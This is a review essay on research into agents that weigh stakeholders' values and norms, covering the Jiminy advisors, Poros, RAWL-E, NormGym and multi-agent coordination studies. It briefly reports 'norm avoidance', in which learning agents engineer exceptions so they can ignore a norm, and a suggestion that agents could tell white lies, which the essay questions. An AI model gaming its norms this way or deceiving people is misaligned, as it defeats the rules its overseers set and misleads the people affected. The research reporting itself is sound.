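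Their example is a border crossing at an airport where the authorities prefer free movement to safety. One possible norm lets everyone cross freely. Six others support safety by requiring, for example, a passport, a security check or a customs form. The older method gave free movement a utility of 2 and safety a utility of 1. Three safety norms together scored 3, so the method chose the checks even though the authorities preferred free movement.

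The new method compares sets of norms by how many of their norms support the most preferred value, and considers less preferred values only to break ties. It therefore chooses free crossing. Serramia and colleagues also show that numerical scores can produce the same result if they preserve the ranking. In the airport example, the free crossing norm scores 7 and the other six score 1 each, so the six together cannot outweigh it.

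Their criticism applies to the Times Square example, where the outcome depends on the exact weight given to privacy, which Harold's ranking of his values does not determine. Harold states that privacy matters more to him than pleasure, recognition or security, each of which has a weight of 1. A weight of 4 for privacy fits that ranking, but so do 3 and 2. If the other numbers stay the same and k is 0.5, a weight of 3 produces a tie between telling everyone and telling only Grace. With a weight of 2, all options have the same largest loss, and telling everyone has the smallest total loss.

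But a ranking alone would not determine what the app should do. Serramia and colleagues' method starts from a single ranking for the whole system, but Frank and Harold rank their values differently, and the method has no step for reconciling their rankings. It also gives the top value absolute priority, so if privacy ranked first, a trivial gain in privacy would outweigh a serious loss of safety. The method selects sets of norms for a society rather than single actions, and it leaves the demotion of values to future work.

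### Agreement through argument

Another approach is to combine people's reasons instead of their ratings. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) proposed a component that advises a machine on moral questions by representing each stakeholder as a source of arguments. In their example, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana and can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police.

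The family's norms support an argument that the parents should deal with it. The manufacturer's norms support protecting customers' privacy unless the law requires a report, and the law's norms support calling the police. The teenager could argue that medical use is not illegal, but the home's sensors indicate recreational use, which defeats that argument. The program looks for consistent sets of arguments that can be defended against every attack. It finds two, one in favour of calling the police and one against.

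The program chooses between them using a ranking of values with legality at the top. Under one method of comparing sets of values, the set containing legality ranks higher and the home calls the police, even though the other set includes responsibility, privacy and autonomy. Under a second method, neither set ranks higher. Liao and colleagues take the ranking of values, which is the hardest decision, as given and expect certification authorities to supply it.

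Ajmeri and colleagues object that this system counts a decision as ethical if all users agree on it, even though it may be unfair to them. That description of the system is inaccurate, since the family does not agree to the call to the police. The worry about fairness is reasonable, and Liao and colleagues list it as an open problem. They note, for example, that a stakeholder who submits norms last could take advantage of knowing everyone else's.

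*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023), published three years after Elessar, gives a fuller version. It explicitly rejects majority rule and sets out three steps for resolving a dilemma. First, the program works out which of the stakeholders' arguments survive attack by the others, which may leave only one decision. If that fails, it merges the stakeholders' norms, so that one stakeholder's knowledge can complete another's argument. If both steps fail, it applies rules that say whose view takes priority in the context, usually that of the stakeholder with the most relevant expertise.

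The program's main advantage over VIKOR is that it can explain its decisions. Frank can learn that it did not publish his location because Harold had forbidden it and no argument defeated the prohibition, which is more informative than a Q of 0.17. The disadvantage is that the method accepts or rejects each argument as a whole. If Frank and Harold both have sound reasons, it cannot account for Harold minding a great deal and Frank only a little, and the last step simply puts one of them first.

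Alcaraz's doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), adapts Jiminy for agents that learn by trial and error. The original program works out in advance which actions are permissible. Alcaraz considers this unrealistic when an agent can't fully observe its surroundings or predict the results of its actions. In his system, the stakeholders' arguments determine after each action whether the agent broke a norm or the circumstances justified an exception. The agent learns to predict violations separately from rewards, so a large reward need not cancel out a violation.

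Alcaraz also identifies problems that would matter for a personal agent. Someone has to write down each stakeholder's rules in detail, and stakeholders may withhold information that others could use against them. Harold, an intelligence analyst, could breach his own privacy by explaining why he wants it. The learning agents may also engage in what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, where an agent deliberately creates the circumstances for an exception so that it can ignore a norm without violating it.

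## The research agenda and what came of it

Ajmeri and colleagues set out a three-sentence research agenda in the 2018 article. They proposed to test Valar with developers, crowdsource data about people's values and sharing decisions, and build agents that learn value preferences on their own. Much of the group's later work instead dealt with agents that explain their conduct and with ethical principles for groups of agents.

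### Testing the method with developers

Ajmeri and colleagues had already run such a test on Arnor, the 2017 method that Valar extends. Over six weeks, 30 graduate computer science students learned a design method and then built an app that sets a phone's ringer. One group used Arnor, and the other used Xipho, an older method for designing personal agents that covers goals and context but not social norms.

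Students who used Arnor spent 13.27 hours on average, compared with 17.72 for those who used Xipho, and found the work easier. The two groups' design models did not differ significantly in quality. Ajmeri and colleagues report no significance test for the hours, so the difference could partly be chance.

They then ran the finished apps through simulated phone calls during a meeting. On average, both groups had correctly implemented 80 percent of the adaptive behaviour the app needed. The Arnor apps drew fewer sanctions in three of the four scenarios and slightly more in the fourth, and compliance with norms was about the same in both groups. Arnor may well make design quicker, but there is little evidence that it produces better apps.

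Valar does not seem to have been tested this way. In his 2019 dissertation, Ajmeri still listed a method to help developers build ethical apps as future work. The University of Bristol's list of the group's publications, which runs to July 2025, has no title that suggests a developer study of Valar.

The Arnor study did not include value modelling, the step that Valar adds, so it can't substitute for a study of Valar. The students had to work out what people in a meeting expect of a phone, which they knew from experience, but they did not have to estimate how much a stranger cares about privacy compared with safety. Even so, Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that the apps mostly reflected the developers' own attitudes to privacy.

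### Finding out what people value

Crowdsourced data could reduce this guesswork. Fogués and colleagues, including Murukannaiah and Singh, had already asked many people what someone should share in situations that involve several people. In the Arnor paper, Ajmeri and colleagues suggested that agents could start with norms drawn from such data and adjust them through use. For Elessar, however, the group relied on its survey of 58 students, a much narrower sample.

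Two years after the 2018 article, Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues argued in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (2020) that asking people directly which values they prefer is likely to be futile. They cite research by Bostyn and colleagues in which people's answers to hypothetical moral dilemmas did not predict what they did in real life. This finding also casts doubt on crowdsourced opinions about imaginary sharing decisions and on the group's own surveys.

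Murukannaiah and colleagues propose that the agent learn instead by observing what its user does, whether the user approves of the agent's actions, and whether other people sanction them. In their example, Charlie is visually impaired and prefers safety to privacy when he travels, so his agent photographs his surroundings and sends the pictures to friends. When Charlie travels with Dave, a friend he trusts, the agent doesn't need to give up privacy this way.

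The agent would have to discover this exception from Charlie's behaviour, but the same behaviour can have several explanations. Charlie might send pictures because he feels unsafe or because he likes to share his trips, and Dave's company should matter only in the first case. Murukannaiah and colleagues say that the agent must reason about why people act as they do, but leave the method to future research.

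The problem is worse for people other than the user. An agent may observe its user every day but somebody like Dr. Drampa only once a year, at a conference. It will therefore know least about the people Ajmeri thinks it should consider besides its user.

### Agents that explain why they broke a norm

Poros, which the group presented in July 2018, is about learning norms rather than values. In his dissertation, Ajmeri introduces it with the example of Alice, who answers her phone in a meeting. If she says her sick father was calling, her colleagues may excuse her. They also learn that the norm against taking calls in meetings has an exception for urgent ones.

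Each Poros agent records past interactions, including the context, the action and other agents' reactions. When a call comes in, the agent uses these records to predict which action would give the people involved the best overall experience. If it breaks a norm, it tells the other agents what they could not observe, such as who was calling and how urgent the call was. The other agents work out what they would have done in that context and approve or disapprove accordingly. All of the agents record the episode, which affects their later decisions.

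Ajmeri simulated societies of 250 or 1,000 agents that moved between homes, parties, meetings, a library and an emergency room. All the agents started with the same norms, such as ignoring calls in the library and answering urgent calls from family. He compared Poros with agents that never changed these norms and with agents that learned from sanctions but exchanged no explanations. The table gives the results for a large, sparsely connected society in which agents gave everyone's payoffs equal weight. Social cohesion is the proportion of agents that judge the actions they observe to comply with the norms.

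| Agents | Social experience | Social cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed norms | 0.55 | 52.5% |
| Learning from sanctions only | 1.21 | 63.5% |
| Poros | 2.19 | 83.2% |

Some of this advantage may come from the scoring. When someone takes a call in a meeting, each bystander in the two comparison societies scores −1, whatever the reason for the call. In the Poros society, a bystander who accepts the reason scores +1, the same as for a silent phone. Ajmeri assumed that a good explanation fully makes up for an interruption, but real colleagues might forgive Alice and still be annoyed that they lost track of the discussion.

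Ajmeri also varied how much weight the agents gave to others. In a small, densely connected society, Poros agents reached 82.0 percent cohesion both when they weighted everyone equally and when they strongly favoured themselves. Cohesion was only 48.4 percent when they gave their neighbours more weight than themselves. Ajmeri attributes this to the considerate agents ignoring calls they should have answered. The caller is also a stakeholder, and an agent that defers to the people nearby can neglect the caller's interests.

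Explanations also reduce privacy. Alice's excuse tells her colleagues that her father is ill, which he may not want them to know. The simulated agents always explained themselves, but Ajmeri says a real agent should weigh the loss of privacy against the sanction it would otherwise face. He leaves this for future work.

He also suggests that agents might tell white lies. For example, a man whose son is in drug rehab could say that the son is in hospital. This would protect the son, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2018 article's requirement that an agent's actions respect instrumental values such as honesty. It could also undermine Poros, whose agents learn exceptions to norms from one another's explanations.

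The dissertation's other suggestions for future research include agents that take account of emotions and agents that use argumentation to infer people's values. Ajmeri also notes that his methods do not formally verify whether the norms that emerge in a society are optimal. Verifying this would require evaluating the society as a whole, the subject of the group's next proposal.

### From one agent to a whole system

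*New Foundations* is a research proposal without experiments. In it, Murukannaiah and colleagues argue that most work on AI ethics considers a single agent, such as a self-driving car that must choose whom to hit. But an agent may carry out an ethical instruction incorrectly or an unethical one correctly, so they want social and technical controls on the whole "sociotechnical system", by which they mean a community of people and organizations together with the software and other resources they use. Ajmeri's statement in his 2023 talk that ethics is inherently a multiagent concern comes from this paper, so he shares this view with his coauthors.

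The first of the proposal's three research themes is a model of ethics that covers both individual agents and systems. An agent's "ethical posture" is how it responds to the values of the people it affects. A system's posture could be to keep disparities between people small or to maximize their total welfare. The model should also represent consent, which can make an otherwise objectionable action legitimate.

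The second theme is analysis. Formal verification, which checks a specification mathematically, might show that a phone agent will always put safety above privacy. Simulation could then show people the effects of living with such agents, such as phones ringing more often in meetings.

The third theme, elicitation, includes negotiation as well as learning value preferences from conduct, as in Charlie's case. Murukannaiah and colleagues would let stakeholders negotiate the norms instead of leaving them to a developer. Each offer would be a specification for the whole system. This would give people more control over the rules they live under, but some would still have no part in decisions once the system was running. In the paper's example of a hospital transfer, the nurse and the physician make decisions, but the patient generally does not.

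A system's posture also needs a justification. Jessica Woodgate, a doctoral researcher at Bristol, has worked with Ajmeri on using principles from moral philosophy to provide one. In *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate (2025) describes their survey of computer science research, which identified 21 principles that researchers had already put into practice. She argues that a principle makes the reasons for a decision explicit, so people can examine them. She accepts that every principle has counterintuitive implications and that different principles can lead to different actions.

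Woodgate also points out that people reasonably disagree about morality, so software built on one moral doctrine may impose it on those who reject it. She plans to study how agents that use principles can also take account of people's beliefs and preferences.

### Learning under ethical principles

Woodgate and colleagues applied one principle, maximin, in RAWL-E, which they presented at a conference in 2025. RAWL-E's agents, the berry gatherers mentioned earlier, learn by trial and error and can eat their berries or throw them to one another. An agent's well-being is the number of days it could survive.

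After each action, the agent checks whether the lowest well-being in the group has changed. In the experiments, it received a bonus of 0.4 if it had raised this minimum and a penalty of 0.4 if it could have done so but chose another action. The bonus or penalty was added to its ordinary rewards for finding and eating berries. Because the check compares agents' well-being, it follows maximin more closely than Elessar's ranking, which compares individual values.

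In one of the two scenarios, each of four agents had its own allotment, and some allotments produced more berries than others. The baseline agents learned the same way and also received a reward for throwing berries to others, but they had no maximin bonus. To keep the comparison fair, Woodgate and colleagues gave RAWL-E agents smaller rewards for finding and eating berries. They ran 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps.

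| Average result | Baseline | RAWL-E |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (0 is perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest individual well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The differences in well-being were statistically significant, but the differences in the fewest berries eaten and in the total eaten were not. The gain in survival was significant but negligible in size. RAWL-E agents also developed more sharing norms. For example, a healthy agent with a moderate supply of berries would throw a berry when a neighbour's well-being was low.

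The rise in the minimum is unsurprising, since the agents received a bonus for raising it. The increase in total well-being is more informative, because it means helping the worst-off did not make the group as a whole worse off. But these agents could observe everyone's exact well-being, which a personal agent can't do. They also learned norms rather than anyone's value preferences, so RAWL-E does not fulfil the 2018 proposal.

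Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, then combined several principles. Their method, PriENE, starts with an egoistic agent that learns to do well for itself. After each action, the agent checks whether total well-being rose (utilitarianism), whether the worst-off agent's well-being rose (maximin) and whether well-being became more equal (egalitarianism). It averages the results of these checks and adds the average to its reward.

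They compared PriENE with societies whose agents each followed a single principle. Every agent could collect berries of only one colour, and some colours were more plentiful than others. The table gives averages over 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps.

| Society | Inequality | Fewest berries | Total berries | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
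| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

Woodgate and Ajmeri emphasize that PriENE had a higher minimum than the maximin society and a higher total than the utilitarian one. However, the egalitarian society had the highest minimum, and the maximin society had the highest total. The results are preliminary, with no significance tests, and some differences are very small.

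In the societies with a single principle, rewarding agents for following it did not reliably produce the outcome it favours. Maximin agents, which tried to help the worst-off, ended with a minimum barely above that of the egoists. Utilitarian agents came third on total berries and had the lowest minimum of all. One possible reason for these results is that the agents register only whether a measure rose or fell, so two small gains outweigh one large loss.

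### Whether language models can learn local norms

Current personal agents usually run on large language models, which have learned many common norms from text. But families and laboratories have their own norms, such as Dr. Drampa's rule about public posts, and an agent may have to infer these from how people behave.

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability with 50 arbitrary norms that models could not already know. A model controls a newcomer in a simulated place such as a café, where it has simple tasks like ordering and leaving. The community has a hidden norm, which might forbid using a certain door or require a zigzag queue. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a visible red cross. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm. The researchers then test it without further learning.

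The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its tasks without breaking the norm in 55.3 percent of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0 percent, which rose to 90.7 percent when the researchers told it the norm. The best human performance, averaged over 25 of the norms, was 88.0 percent. For these models, working out the norm was much harder than following it, which supports Ajmeri's practice of describing the norms to agents explicitly.

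The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a mistaken belief while other agents made 173 moves that contradicted it, and revised it only after its own move drew a sanction. This is a bad way to learn privacy norms, because the first violation may already have revealed where somebody is. Real norms may also be harder to learn than these, since people often disapprove silently or much later. On the other hand, people can explain what they object to, as Poros agents do, whereas these models saw only a red cross.

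### One agent per user

Even agents that know the norms have to coordinate. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, against a single coordinator that served everyone. They used 77 scenarios in four settings where users' requests competed for a limited resource but left room for compromise. The table gives results for two Claude models in three of the settings, with teams whose agents could message one another.

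| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget, share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code changes before a deadline, share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Full clinic, urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

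The fourth setting is the closest to Ajmeri's examples. Personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In at least 94 percent of the completed team runs, the request had been sent to the agent that placed the order. But agents often ordered before reading their messages, so that agent had the request in view when ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of runs, depending on the model.

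Each of these agents started with only its own user's request and no model of the other users' values. They were not SIPAs, so the study does not show that Ajmeri's design would fail, but it shows how much the design depends on agents getting information in time. For example, Elessar can protect Harold's privacy only if Frank's agent knows Harold's preferences when it acts.

Valar also has no step in which agents agree on which of them should act when several may act at once. In the computing-budget setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. A group of SIPAs could all take the same person's interests into account and still each leave the necessary action to another.

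A single coordinator would avoid some of these problems, but it would need everybody's private information, and no user could count on its loyalty. Paliskara and colleagues also found ways to improve teams while keeping one agent per user. In the clinic, more specific instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95.3 percent, higher than the rate for a coordinator without those instructions. For group orders, the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this change, 73.1 percent of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed succeeded, compared with 45.5 percent when the researchers simply ran them again.

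Blocking checkout is the kind of technical control that Murukannaiah and colleagues had called for, since it changes the system rather than any agent's values. But only someone in charge of the system can impose it, such as a clinic or an ordering service. A group of friends whose agents come from different companies may have nobody in that position.
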